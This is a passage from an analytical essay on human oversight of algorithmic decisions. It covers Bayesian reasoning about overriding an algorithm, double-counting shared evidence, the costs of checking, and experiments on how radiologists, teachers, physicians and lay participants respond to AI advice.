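Each additional error that the counsellor and the algorithm share removes one justified disagreement and one unjustified one. Unjustified disagreements outnumber justified ones by 10 percentage points, the gap in accuracy, so removing equal numbers of both leaves a smaller share of the remaining disagreements justified. If the counsellor shared all of the algorithm's errors, she could not correct any of them.

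The second set of numbers, from the example with shared errors, is probably more realistic. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared people with AI models on 3,957 questions of the kind that arise in overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, where 0 means unrelated, compared with 0.40 in the example. Panels of three people were right where Anthropic's Sonnet model was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, and Sonnet was right where the panels were wrong on 15.5%. The panels and the model were therefore close in accuracy, and each could in principle have corrected many of the other's mistakes.

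Help from the model seems to reduce a panel's potential to correct it. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, unassisted panels were right 36.7% of the time, while panels whose members saw three candidate answers from the model were right only 20.6% of the time. Shi and colleagues caution that this comparison does not establish cause, but it is consistent with the worry that a reviewer who sees the output first will adopt the algorithm's errors in addition to making her own.

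The same formula applies to Kempt and Nagel's proposed rule of disagreement, which has a physician consult a colleague whenever the system contradicts her. Suppose a second counsellor, also right 75% of the time and independent of everyone, breaks each tie. Then s is 75%, f is 25%, and accuracy rises to 88.1%. But if her errors overlap with the algorithm's as much as the first counsellor's do, and the two counsellors' errors are otherwise unrelated, s falls to 33% and f to 18%. Accuracy is then 84%, slightly worse than using the algorithm alone. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) models a rule of this kind. When people's errors resemble each other's but not the machine's, the rule beats both the machine and a three-person vote in some cases where the vote would otherwise have won.

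A reviewer also rarely knows exactly how good the algorithm is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, identify conditions under which she can still be sure of gaining from its output. If the output is at least somewhat informative and its errors do not tend to go in the same direction as hers, a cautious way of using it is guaranteed to help. If their errors do tend to go in the same direction, she has that guarantee only when the algorithm is good enough, and her own judgement poor enough, to make up for the correlation. They found correlations between the errors of people and OpenAI's GPT-5 models of 0.96 on one set of forecasting questions and 0.22 on predictions of social science experiment results. Some of the 0.96 correlation is probably unavoidable, because an event nobody could foresee makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

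### How far an output should move a belief

The formula describes many cases at once, but the counsellor has one graduate in front of her. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an output should change her mind about him. It is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it won't:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the algorithm is to give a high rating to someone who will stay out of work than to someone who won't. Suppose it is 4. If the counsellor gave the graduate a 0.20 chance of long-term unemployment, the odds were 0.25. The high rating multiplies those odds by 4, which makes them 1, a probability of 0.50. If she gave him a 0.02 chance, the odds rise from about 0.020 to 0.082, and the probability rises only to about 0.075.

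The same output should therefore move one counsellor by 30 points and another by less than 6. The second counsellor has given the algorithm the right weight, though she may seem to have ignored it. But she needs a good reason for her initial estimate of 0.02. Among jobseekers she is this sure about, only about 2 in 100 should end up long-term unemployed. If her certainty comes from a stereotype about graduates, applying Bayes' rule will carry the mistake into her conclusion.

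Bayes' rule also explains the 1.9. Assume that half of all jobseekers stay out of work and that each party is equally accurate about both halves. The algorithm's 85% accuracy then gives a likelihood ratio of about 5.7, and the counsellor's 75% gives a ratio of 3. When they disagree, the odds favour the algorithm by 5.7 to 3, or 1.9 to 1. To justify an override, she needs evidence stronger than 5.7 to 1, which means being more than 85% sure before she sees the output. A counsellor who is right 75% of the time overall may well have such cases if she is 95% sure of some jobseekers and nearly guessing about others, provided that she is right about as often as her confidence implies.

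Automation neglect means giving an algorithm's output less weight than its accuracy warrants. It differs from having a firm prior, and telling the two apart requires measuring the reviewer's belief before and after they see the output. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which radiologists underweighted the AI's predictions and also mistakenly treated them as independent of what they already knew.

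### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying odds in this way is correct only if the algorithm's output adds evidence the reviewer has not already used. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. A physician and an AI each flag 70% of people who have it and 1% of people who don't. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5%, and two independent flags raise it to 83.1%.

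Suppose both flags come from the same shadow on the same X-ray, and the AI reads it just as the physician does. The AI's flag then adds no information, and the probability is still 6.5%. A physician who multiplies the odds again will think the patient very probably has the disease.

The model's rating already takes the graduate's degree into account, so if the job centre counsellor accepts the rating as a fair summary of his file and then lowers it because he has a degree, she counts the degree twice. She would have a stronger case for the override if she had reason to think that the model gives degrees the wrong weight, but one graduate's file cannot support that claim.

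Amin and colleagues calculate how much a reviewer's information can overlap with the algorithm's before seeing its output harms her estimates, assuming she always treats the output as independent of what she knows. If she already has less than half of the algorithm's information, the output improves her estimates however weak the algorithm is. If she has more than half, a weak algorithm makes them worse. In one example, she has two thirds of the algorithm's information, and her own evidence is as precise as the general knowledge she started with. The output then harms her estimates until the algorithm is about two thirds as precise as her own evidence, and once it is about 11% more precise than her evidence, the organisation does better to use the algorithm alone. Having her review the output is useful only in the narrow range between those two levels.

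In this model, seeing the algorithm's output never leaves a reviewer worse off if she corrects for the overlap between the facts it used and the facts she already has. The harm comes from counting the shared facts twice, so it is worth showing her which facts the algorithm used.

### Broken legs

The best argument for letting people override an algorithm comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who spent much of his career arguing that formulas predict better than clinicians. He imagined a formula that reliably predicts whether a certain professor will go to the cinema on a given evening. Someone who learns that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula and predict that he will stay home. The formula has no variable for broken legs because they are so rare.

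The broken leg avoids both problems with ordinary overrides. The formula doesn't include the fact, so nobody counts it twice, and its likelihood ratio is very large. The jobseeker's signed employment contract is another such fact. If the algorithm gives him an 85% chance of staying out of work, and such contracts are 100 times more common among people who soon start a job than among those who don't, the contract lowers that chance to about 5%.

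Real broken legs are rare, however, and a few imaginary ones can cancel their benefit. Suppose 2 jobseekers in every 100 have a decisive fact that the algorithm lacks and that makes its output wrong. The counsellor spots both, but she also thinks she sees such a fact in a tenth of the other 98 cases, where the algorithm is right 85% of the time. She therefore makes about ten unfounded overrides, of which roughly eight replace a correct prediction and one or two happen to fix a wrong one. Even though she caught both real cases, accuracy is nearly five percentage points lower than if she had always followed the algorithm. To break even, she would have to imagine a broken leg in no more than about 3% of the other cases.

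In 1989 Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl wrote that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions. A reviewer who is surprised by an output looks for a reason to reject it, and she usually finds one because every file contains something unusual. If she can explain a gap in a graduate's employment history, she may feel she knows something the model doesn't, though the model may have learned from thousands of people with similar gaps. Epistemic conflict makes this worse because she starts looking for exceptions when an output contradicts her beliefs.

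Broken-leg cases show that some disagreements are justified, but not that s is large enough compared with f. An organisation could reasonably require a counsellor to state which fact the algorithm lacked before she overrides it.

### When checking is worth its cost

Checking takes time, and an organisation has to compare that with what it gains. Let J be the share of all cases that are justified disagreements and U the share that are unjustified ones. If a wrong decision costs L and checking one case costs c, checking is worthwhile when

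(J × s − U × f) × L > c

If errors are independent and the counsellor overrides the algorithm in 60% of justified disagreements and 20% of unjustified ones, the part in brackets is 0.025. If a wrong rating costs the service €2,000, the service should pay up to €50 per check (0.025 × €2,000).

If the algorithm were instead right 98% of the time and the counsellor's ability stayed the same, J would fall to 1.5% and U would rise to 24.5%. Her overrides would then improve accuracy only if s were more than 16 times f, which is much harder to achieve. If she kept overriding as she did before, she would lower accuracy from 98% to 94%.

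Her habits would probably change too. *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (Zerilli and colleagues, 2019) defines the "control problem" as people's tendency to become complacent, over-reliant or unduly diffident when they supervise a reliable system. A counsellor who expects one error in every fifty files has little reason to read each one closely. The economist Fabrizio Dell'Acqua has modelled this incentive and tested it on recruiters. As her attention falls, s falls too. If she stops overriding altogether, s and f are both zero, and the organisation pays c for every case without any benefit.

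Zerilli and colleagues conclude that, with some exceptions, nobody should use algorithmic tools for high-stakes decisions unless the tools are significantly better than people. The condition above gives their view some support. The expected loss from complacency can never exceed J × L per case, and J cannot exceed the algorithm's error rate, so inattention matters little when errors are very rare and do little harm. A system is dangerous when it is good enough that people stop watching it but still makes errors that matter. One missed error in 10,000 may be tolerable in sorting jobseekers but not in flying aircraft, where L is so large that even a tiny J can justify a great deal of checking, provided that s has not collapsed.

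They favour dividing the work so that people and algorithms each handle the parts they are better at. This gives the person something to do besides watching, although someone still has to decide which parts each does best.

### Choosing which cases to send to a reviewer

If checking every case is impractical, sending the reviewer the cases in which she is most likely to disagree with the algorithm may bring little benefit. The rate of disagreement is J + U, while the benefit from sending a case depends on J × s − U × f, which can be close to zero for a group of cases even when disagreement is high.

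Suppose the counsellor disagrees with the algorithm about 40 of every 100 graduates and is right about 4 of them. Among 100 jobseekers who have recently moved from abroad, whose records contain little information, she disagrees about 15 and is right about 10. If her decision always stands, her reviews add a net 32 errors among the graduates and remove a net 5 among the newcomers. A service that sent her the group she disagreed about most often would send her the graduates, where her false belief does the most damage.

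Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different method in *When Should Humans Step In?*, which uses scientific peer review to study which parts of a case to send to a person. An AI scores a paper on ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and a rule picks a few aspects for a human reviewer to judge as well. Under a linear model, the value of asking about an aspect is the product of how much human judgement of it varies in ways the AI's scores cannot predict and how strongly that unpredicted part bears on the outcome.

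The size of the gap between AI and human scores is not a factor in the product. If an AI scores every paper two points too high for clarity, the gap is large, but anyone can subtract two points, so correcting it would waste a human reviewer's time. An AI that gives nearly every paper the same score for originality may have a smaller average gap but leave the reviewer much more to find out.

On 3,408 submissions to a machine learning conference, the AI's scores combined with human judgements of three well-chosen aspects predicted a paper's average review score about as well as human judgements of all ten. Choosing the aspects with the greatest predicted disagreement did clearly worse. With two aspects, it added 0.08 to 0.14 points to the average error, when the whole difference between AI scores alone and full human review was only about 0.2 points for one of the models. Tan and colleagues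 used a language model to extract the human judgements from existing reviews, so nobody has yet tried the rule on working reviewers. They also didn't test it on whole cases, though the arithmetic of J and U suggests it would apply to them.

It is harder to find the cases where a person would be right and the algorithm wrong. Shi and colleagues tested many rules that use confidence scores to choose between a human's answer and a model's. Across 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and human–AI pairing, even the best rule for each combination scored an average of 0.3 points lower than using only the better of the two sources. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists' errors in updating can be corrected, it is usually best to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help.

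Rules learned from past cases also have trouble with "broken legs", rare facts that should change the decision. Only 1.6% to 3.8% of the reviews that Tan and colleagues used discussed ethics, so their rule never chose that aspect, however serious a paper's ethical problems were. They recommend that people always judge such aspects, and that reviewers fully examine a random sample of cases. A job centre could do the same by having counsellors ask every jobseeker about recent job offers and fully review some files chosen at random.

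## Experiments on how prior beliefs shape the response to an algorithm

Experimenters measure how much an algorithm's output changes people's beliefs by asking them to estimate a probability before and after they see the output.

### Guessing ages with an AI assistant

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, collected 60,252 pairs of beliefs, reported before and after an algorithm's message, from 377 people in the United States. (DGP stands for data-generating process, which here means the process that determines which message the algorithm gives.) Each participant saw 160 photographs of faces and used a slider to show how likely it was that each person had been over 21 when the picture was taken, which was true of half the faces. A pop-up from an "AI Assistant" then read either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and the participant could move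 the slider again. One answer, drawn at random from all the first and second answers, determined the chance of a $6 bonus, which gave participants a financial reason to report both honestly. Participants got no feedback on whether they were right.

Half of the participants knew nothing about the assistant's reliability. The others learned that it was right about 76% of the time, and each pop-up reminded them how often the assistant recognised people over 21 (83%) and under 21 (70%).

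Participants' beliefs were on the correct side of 50% in 61.8% of rounds before the advice and 66.2% after it. The assistant was right in 76.3% of rounds, so copying it every time would have improved their accuracy by more than three times as much. Knowing the assistant's accuracy made no detectable difference to participants' final accuracy. This is less surprising given that those who hadn't seen the true figure guessed 67% on average, while those who had seen it still said 68%.

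How much people changed their estimates depended heavily on their initial beliefs. Those who were at least 90% sure that someone was over 21 moved by less than one percentage point on average when the assistant agreed, but their average belief fell from 97.6% to 77.6% when it disagreed. People who initially put the chance that someone was over 21 at 10% or less went from 2.5% to 31.8% on average after reading "More likely Over 21". Those who started between 40% and 50% moved only about 8 points after reading the same message.

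The strongest conflicts therefore produced the largest changes in belief, but probably didn't reverse the most yes-or-no answers. A participant who goes from 2.5% to 31.8% still thinks the person is under 21 and would still override the assistant if she had to answer yes or no, whereas a move from 45% to 53% would change her answer. These figures are averages that combine people who moved a long way with many who didn't move at all. Participants left the slider where it was in 78.6% of rounds, and 32 of them never moved it.

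Kovach and colleagues sum up the pattern in four properties, which they tested on the whole sample and on each participant.

| Property | Meaning | Participants who passed |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | On average, belief moves towards the recommendation or stays put | 100.0% |
| Monotonicity | Higher starting beliefs do not lead to lower final ones | 97.3% |
| Reactionary updating | Belief moves at least as far when the recommendation contradicts it more strongly | 99.7% |
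| Threshold updating | Past a certain point, a recommendation that confirms the belief no longer moves it | 46.7% |

The first three percentages come from tests that were easy to pass. A participant failed one only if her answers significantly contradicted the property it tested, so someone who never touched the slider passed all three. The test for threshold updating was harder because it required signs of a cut-off after both recommendations. Overall, 44.3% of participants passed all four tests and 55.2% failed exactly one.

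For the sample as a whole, the thresholds were 0.620 after "More likely Over 21" and 0.310 after "More likely Under 21". A participant who already saw a 65% chance that a person was over 21 typically became no surer when the assistant agreed. If the assistant's errors were unrelated to the participant's, that estimate should have risen to about 84%.

The thresholds were nearly the same when the assistant was right (0.62 and 0.31) and when it was wrong (0.62 and 0.29), and all four properties held in both cases. Participants showed little sign of being able to tell which recommendations to resist.

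### Why Bayes-like formulas fit badly

Economists often describe imperfect updating with a formula from David Grether, which adds two exponents to Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = (prior odds)^d × (likelihood ratio)^b

If the exponents b and d are both 1, the formula is Bayes' rule. Agarwal and colleagues define automation neglect as b smaller than d, meaning that a person gives the algorithm's evidence less weight than her own. Kovach and colleagues fitted the formula to their data, with an extra term for a general lean towards "over 21", and got b = 0.51 and d = 0.78, so their participants showed automation neglect by this definition.

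But when the assistant contradicted participants, their beliefs moved more if they started near 0% or 100% than if they started near 50%. The formula predicts the reverse, because multiplying the odds moves a belief a lot when it is near 50% and hardly at all when it is near 0% or 100%.

Kovach and colleagues compared it with two rules meant for advice of unknown reliability. Under the contraction rule, which comes from Ke, Wu and Zhao, a person mixes her old belief with a fixed belief that she takes the recommendation to stand for:

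new belief = ε × old belief + (1 − ε) × ρ

For "More likely Over 21", the estimates were ε = 0.70 and ρ = 0.85. A person who follows this rule always moves her belief 30% of the way to 85%, so she changes it more when it starts further from 85%.

Under inertial updating, a person moves part of the way towards the nearest belief that is compatible with the recommendation. "More likely Over 21" is compatible with any probability from 50% upwards, so someone at 10% moves towards 50%, while someone at 80% stays there because her belief already fits. People moved an estimated 56% of the way.

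The table applies each rule, using these estimates, to three starting beliefs after the message "More likely Over 21". The last row shows roughly what participants with similar starting beliefs did.

| | Starts at 2.5% | Starts at 45% | Starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule, with the assistant's true error rates | 7% | 69% | 98% |
| Grether's formula | 10% | 62% | 95% |
| Contraction rule | 27% | 57% | 92% |
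| Inertial updating | 29% | 48% | 95% |
| Participants | 32% | 53% | 95% |

Grether's formula captured 42.0% of the predictable variation in final beliefs, the contraction rule 90.9% and inertial updating 91.4%. Inertial updating has one adjustable number, while the contraction rule has four. The contraction rule also predicts, strangely, that a very confident person becomes less sure when the assistant agrees with her (last column). A looser version of inertial updating, in which people can take "more likely" to mean more than 50%, captured 95.3%. Kovach and Tserenjigmid helped devise inertial updating, so a test by someone else would be welcome, although the rule also did well on data held back from the fitting.

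Kovach and colleagues sorted participants into two types and estimated that Grether's formula described about a third of them better than the looser version of inertial updating did.

The average pattern may not be irrational. Kovach and colleagues point out that a Bayesian whose belief is exactly 0% can never change it, whatever the evidence, while their participants often moved away from the ends of the scale. But this argument assumes that participants who set the slider to 0% were completely certain. Participants' first answers were badly overconfident. The median participant had a mean squared error of 0.267, while someone who answered 50% to every photograph would have scored 0.25. A person who is partly aware of her overconfidence has a good reason to move a long way when the assistant contradicts a confident guess, because the contradiction is evidence about her own judgement as well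 as about the face. Kovach and colleagues mention this kind of reassessment as a possible explanation, but their experiment was not set up to test it.

If that is what happened, reactionary updating would help a counsellor whose confidence about graduates rests on a stereotype, but hurt one who is confident because she has seen a jobseeker's signed employment contract.

### Radiologists reading chest X-rays

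The people judging faces had no special training, had no information about a face that the assistant lacked, and typically finished a round in about seven seconds. Agarwal and colleagues ran a much more realistic experiment with 227 professional radiologists, most of whom worked for companies that read scans remotely for American healthcare providers. The radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford's hospital system, gave a probability for each possible abnormality, and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up. Sometimes they also saw the patient's clinical history, the AI's probabilities (based only on the X-ray), or both.

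Most of the radiologists read each patient's X-ray once, with the experimental conditions in random order. To measure beliefs before and after seeing the AI's output, the researchers had 33 radiologists in Vietnam read 60 patients' X-rays four times, once in each experimental condition, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. Another 35 read 50 patients' X-rays without the AI and then again with it. Few chest conditions have a definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

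On that measure the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of its prediction and a radiologist's own reading would have been more accurate than 86% of them. Seeing the AI's prediction moved the radiologists' probabilities 18.3% closer to it but did not improve their average accuracy. The clinical history did reduce their average distance from the specialists' verdict, by 4.0%.

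The average was flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The AI helped radiologists who were unsure and hurt those who were confident that nothing was wrong. It also helped when it gave a very low probability of disease and hurt when it gave an intermediate one.

Agarwal and colleagues fitted Grether's formula and found b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so an AI prediction that should have multiplied a radiologist's odds by 10 multiplied them by only about 1.8. This is severe automation neglect, but neglect alone can't explain why the AI made some readings worse. A radiologist who gives good evidence too little weight still moves in the right direction, but not far enough.

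The damage came from the radiologists' other mistake, which was to treat the AI's reading of the same image as independent of their own. This can even move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray and puts the chance of disease at 60%, while the AI puts it at 30%, and 10% of all patients have the disease. Taken by itself, the AI's figure is evidence of disease because it is three times the rate among all patients. But the AI has analysed the same shadow, and 30% may be unusually low for an X-ray with such a shadow, in which case she should lower her estimate. If she treats the figure as independent evidence and gives it the weight that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, she raises her estimate to 67%.

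The radiologists' answers showed this pattern. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it reported higher probabilities on average than those who didn't, although correct updating would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues also grouped the assessments by how ignoring the overlap should affect a radiologist. In the 22.5% where it should send her the wrong way, seeing the AI's prediction increased the average distance from the specialists' verdict by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the 25.1% where she should still move the right way without going too far, the distance fell by 0.095. In the rest, where she might overshoot, it rose by 0.032. Weighted by frequency, the three effects nearly cancel out.

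### Why experts and lay people may differ

The fitted exponents suggest that the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about 30% of the weight they gave their own, and that the people judging faces gave it about 65%. This gap does not show that experts are more stubborn, because the two experiments differed in almost every way besides expertise.

Some of the gap may be justified. The AI outperformed 98.4% of the people judging faces but only 78% of the radiologists, so the radiologists had more reason to trust their own judgment. Their unaided probabilities also contained information that the AI's prediction did not. Neither point justifies the whole gap, because Agarwal and colleagues' formula already accounts for how informative each source is, and someone who updated perfectly would have both exponents equal to 1.

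Confidence probably matters too. The people judging faces gave the assistant an average weight of 34%, but those who rated their confidence in their first answers 10 points higher (out of 100) gave it about 3 percentage points less. Years of training could plausibly lead radiologists to give an AI less weight too. Agarwal and colleagues report that how well radiologists know their own accuracy predicts which of them gain from the AI, while neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably does.

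The form of the advice also differed. "More likely Over 21" either agrees with a person's belief or contradicts it. A probability of 30% is harder to classify, because radiologists whose own estimates are 10% or 60% can both read it as disagreement, while one whose estimate is 20% may read it as support. Kovach and colleagues re-analysed the radiologists' data using only the cases where the AI's probability was above 66% or below 33%. They found suggestive evidence that radiologists also changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted a firm belief.

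That result does not fit well with the formula Agarwal and colleagues took from Grether, under which firm beliefs should hardly move. Part of the reason may be that the researchers kept the odds manageable by counting any probability below 5% as 5% and any above 95% as 95%. The competing rules differ most at those extremes. Both research teams agree that people gave the algorithm too little weight, but it is less clear which formula best describes experts.

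### Beliefs about the person in the file

In the experiments on faces and X-rays, the prior belief was a judgement about one case. The counsellor's belief concerns graduates as a group, and beliefs about groups can be prejudices. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) tested for selective adherence based on a stereotype in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*.

The participants, all in the Netherlands, played members of a school board that could keep only two of three new teachers. Each teacher had a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Some participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and others read that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose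 whether to trust the scores or the evaluations.

In the first study, with 605 citizens, only 11.5% followed the score and let the lowest-scoring teacher go when the score came from an algorithm, and 11.9% did when it came from consultants. In the second study, with 904 citizens, the figures were 10.8% and 9.5%. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that there was no automation bias, which they define for this purpose as following an algorithm more than a human expert given the same contrary evidence. They could not test whether people followed the score too often or too seldom given its accuracy, because the invented teachers had no real future performance to check. If participants had believed the 95%, overriding the score nine times out of ten would look more like automation neglect.

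The second study also varied the surname of the teacher with the lowest score. Some participants saw a typical Dutch surname, like those of the other two teachers, while others saw El Amrani, a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% followed the low score when the teacher was called El Amrani and 8.6% when the teacher had a Dutch surname. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc take this as evidence of selective adherence.

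The evidence is weak for algorithms in particular. The difference was significant only on a preplanned one-sided test (p = 0.042), and most of it came from participants who thought consultants had produced the score (12.9% versus 6.2%). Among those who thought an algorithm had produced it, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc note that these two gaps do not differ significantly, so the study can't show that stereotypes matter less when the advice comes from an algorithm, but it also gives little reason to believe that they matter much in that case.

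Another limitation is that every participant saw El Amrani with the lowest score. Some may have been more willing to dismiss a Moroccan-Dutch teacher regardless of the advice. To show that the stereotype changed how people used the score, the researchers would have needed to compare how participants treated her with and without the score.

The third study repeated the experiment with 1,345 Dutch civil servants in February 2021, and the result for names reversed. Of the 1,203 civil servants of Dutch descent, 5.0% followed the low score when it belonged to El Amrani and 8.3% when it belonged to a teacher with a Dutch name. Civil servants were also less willing to follow an algorithm (4.8%) than to follow consultants (8.6%).

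Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute this mainly to timing. The Dutch government had resigned a month earlier over the childcare benefits scandal, which involved an algorithm that used nationality to flag families for fraud checks. When asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm, a third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal. The researchers also consider two other explanations. Civil servants may be less prejudiced, though the researchers doubt this because of other research on discrimination by officials. Respondents may also have wanted to look fair because the survey panel had links to the government.

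Their explanation fits the distrust of algorithms fairly well. Among the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies use algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanation is harder to confirm for the effect of the names. Civil servants were also more lenient toward El Amrani when the score came from consultants, and nobody had run the experiment on civil servants before the scandal. They would have given the same answers whether they had learned a lasting lesson, were temporarily scared or wanted to look fair.

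### Beliefs about the algorithm itself

A reviewer may also believe, for example, that algorithms are strict, competent, or blind to circumstances. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether teachers correct a wrong grade differently when they think an AI gave it.

Goulas and colleagues recruited 1,339 teachers across Greece. Each saw one student's exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10, labeled at random as coming from either a colleague or an AI grader. A checklist marked each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8 and the suggestion was three points too harsh. For the others, only one was correct, so the fair grade was 2 and the suggestion was three points too lenient. The teachers then gave their own grade, and the researchers measured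 how far it was from the fair one.

| Suggested grade | Average distance from fair grade, "colleague" label | Average distance from fair grade, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers' grades were further from the fair grade under the AI label than under the colleague label. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.30 points, or 22% of the distance under the colleague label. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. When the suggestion was too lenient, they found no significant difference between the labels, but the estimate was imprecise and compatible with an effect of 0.4 points in either direction.

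The table also shows that teachers ended up further from the fair grade when the suggestion was too lenient, regardless of who had supposedly made it. Perhaps many of them dislike giving anyone 2 out of 10. If so, their beliefs about grading did more to let errors through than the AI label did.

Goulas and colleagues attribute the label's effect to the teachers' opinions of the grader. They find that perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the effect on harsh grades and perceived responsibility for about 47%. They estimated the two separately, so the shares can add up to more than 100%. This explanation is hard to accept as it stands. Goulas and colleagues say teachers saw the AI as more able than a colleague, but they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability lower than a colleague's in both scenarios, though by a smaller margin when the grade was harsh. Teachers also gave these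 ratings after choosing their own grade, so some may have been justifying that choice.

The checklist makes the main finding more worrying, because teachers only had to count the correct answers, not judge them, and many still gave grades well below the fair one. The effect of the label seemed largest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The differences between these groups and other teachers are uncertain, but they do not support the idea that people who are comfortable with technology make better reviewers.

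The experiments suggest that labelling advice as human or algorithmic has modest and inconsistent effects. Dutch citizens treated algorithms and consultants alike, Dutch civil servants trusted the algorithm less, and Greek teachers deferred to the AI more, but only when it was harsh. Kovach and colleagues also re-analysed an earlier experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues, in which lay participants received the same advice under either a human or an AI label, and found that beliefs changed similarly under both labels. This fits Wan and colleagues' argument that general trust in algorithms cannot explain single decisions.

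### What stated beliefs miss about real caseloads

When researchers ask reviewers what they believe before showing them the algorithm's output, they get a baseline that final decisions alone don't provide. Neither the school board experiment nor the grading experiment did this. When a Greek teacher left a grade near 5, we can't tell whether she first thought it should be 8 and then deferred to the algorithm, or never counted the correct answers.

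Asking people for an estimate before they see the algorithm's may itself change how they respond to it. Someone who has entered 10% on a slider may be reluctant to change it, which could explain some of the rounds in which participants judging faces kept their first estimate. A counsellor who sees the model's rating before forming a view has no first answer to defend. The radiologists' experiment offers some reassurance, because many of them saw the AI's prediction from the start and the average results were similar however the researchers arranged the readings.

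The mix of cases also matters. Half of the faces belonged to people over 21, and all the teachers' scores conflicted with their written evaluations. In a real caseload, the outcome the algorithm is meant to detect may be rare, and most outputs may be unsurprising. A reviewer who sees one conflict a day might handle it more carefully than one who sees a conflict every few seconds, or might have stopped checking by the time it appears. Goulas and colleagues make a similar point about grading, where ambiguity, fatigue and time pressure could either increase or reduce teachers' reliance on an AI.

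None of the participants had to deal with the consequences of a real decision. The radiologists' task came closest to normal work. They used a familiar kind of interface and were about as accurate as the hospital radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays. But no patient depended on them, and the researchers offered some of them, chosen at random, a bonus for accuracy, which made no significant difference. A counsellor may have to explain an override to her manager or a high rating to the jobseeker, and an experiment in which participants move a slider doesn't reproduce this.

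A probability also doesn't show the reason for it. Two counsellors who both raise their estimate from 5% to 30% after seeing a high rating give identical answers, even if one had seen a signed contract and should hardly have raised it, while the other was relying on a stereotype and may not have raised it enough.

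## Experiments on whether reviewers catch wrong outputs

To test whether reviewers can tell wrong outputs from right ones, an experimenter needs cases with known answers. She can then compare the share of wrong outputs that reviewers override with the share of right outputs they override.

### Physicians and a failing heart-sound system

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 30 physicians, 19 of them still in residency, and 18 final-year medical students classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. All participants read that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had edited its recommendations so that nine out of ten were right in the first block of recordings, six in the second, five in the third and none in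 the fourth. In the fourth block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that the system was malfunctioning.

The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. At first they did worse than the system, which was right 90% of the time. In the later blocks they did better than the system but worse than physicians working without it. Half of the participants classified each sound before they saw the recommendation, and the accuracy of these unaided answers did not decline. The recordings had therefore not become harder, and the system's bad advice was lowering the physicians' accuracy.

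The last block is the easiest to interpret because every recommendation was wrong, so participants were right exactly when they overrode it, which they did 58% of the time. If they also overrode 58% of the wrong recommendations in the first block, they must have overridden about 16% of the right ones to be right 81% of the time. On this rough estimate, they could tell wrong outputs from right ones, but they could do that simply by listening to the heart, without any special skill at oversight.

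Few of the 48 physicians realised that the system was failing. Afterwards, only six mentioned that it had become less reliable, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes. Average trust in the system fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Physicians who answered first also became less confident in their unaided answers, although these were as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

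Given that figure, the doubt was reasonable in any single case. But if a physician is right 80% of the time and her errors are unrelated to the system's, she and the system should disagree on only about two recordings in ten. In the last block, she would disagree with it on about eight. The number of disagreements was good evidence of a malfunction, even though no single disagreement was, and a hospital could count them automatically. Schlicker and colleagues also think that hospitals and developers may be better placed than a busy physician to detect such failures.

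A real system would rarely collapse this fast or this completely. Everyone also saw the blocks in the same order, so fatigue may have contributed to the decline.

### Large errors and small ones

A reviewer who misses many small errors could still be useful if she catches the worst ones. Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested this in *Putting a human in the loop* with 292 people, most of them students in Zurich. Participants predicted how 20 American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test, using nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and family background. They received a recommended percentile rank from either a statistical model or another person, and the two sources gave almost identical recommendations. Some participants had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while 184 could adjust it.

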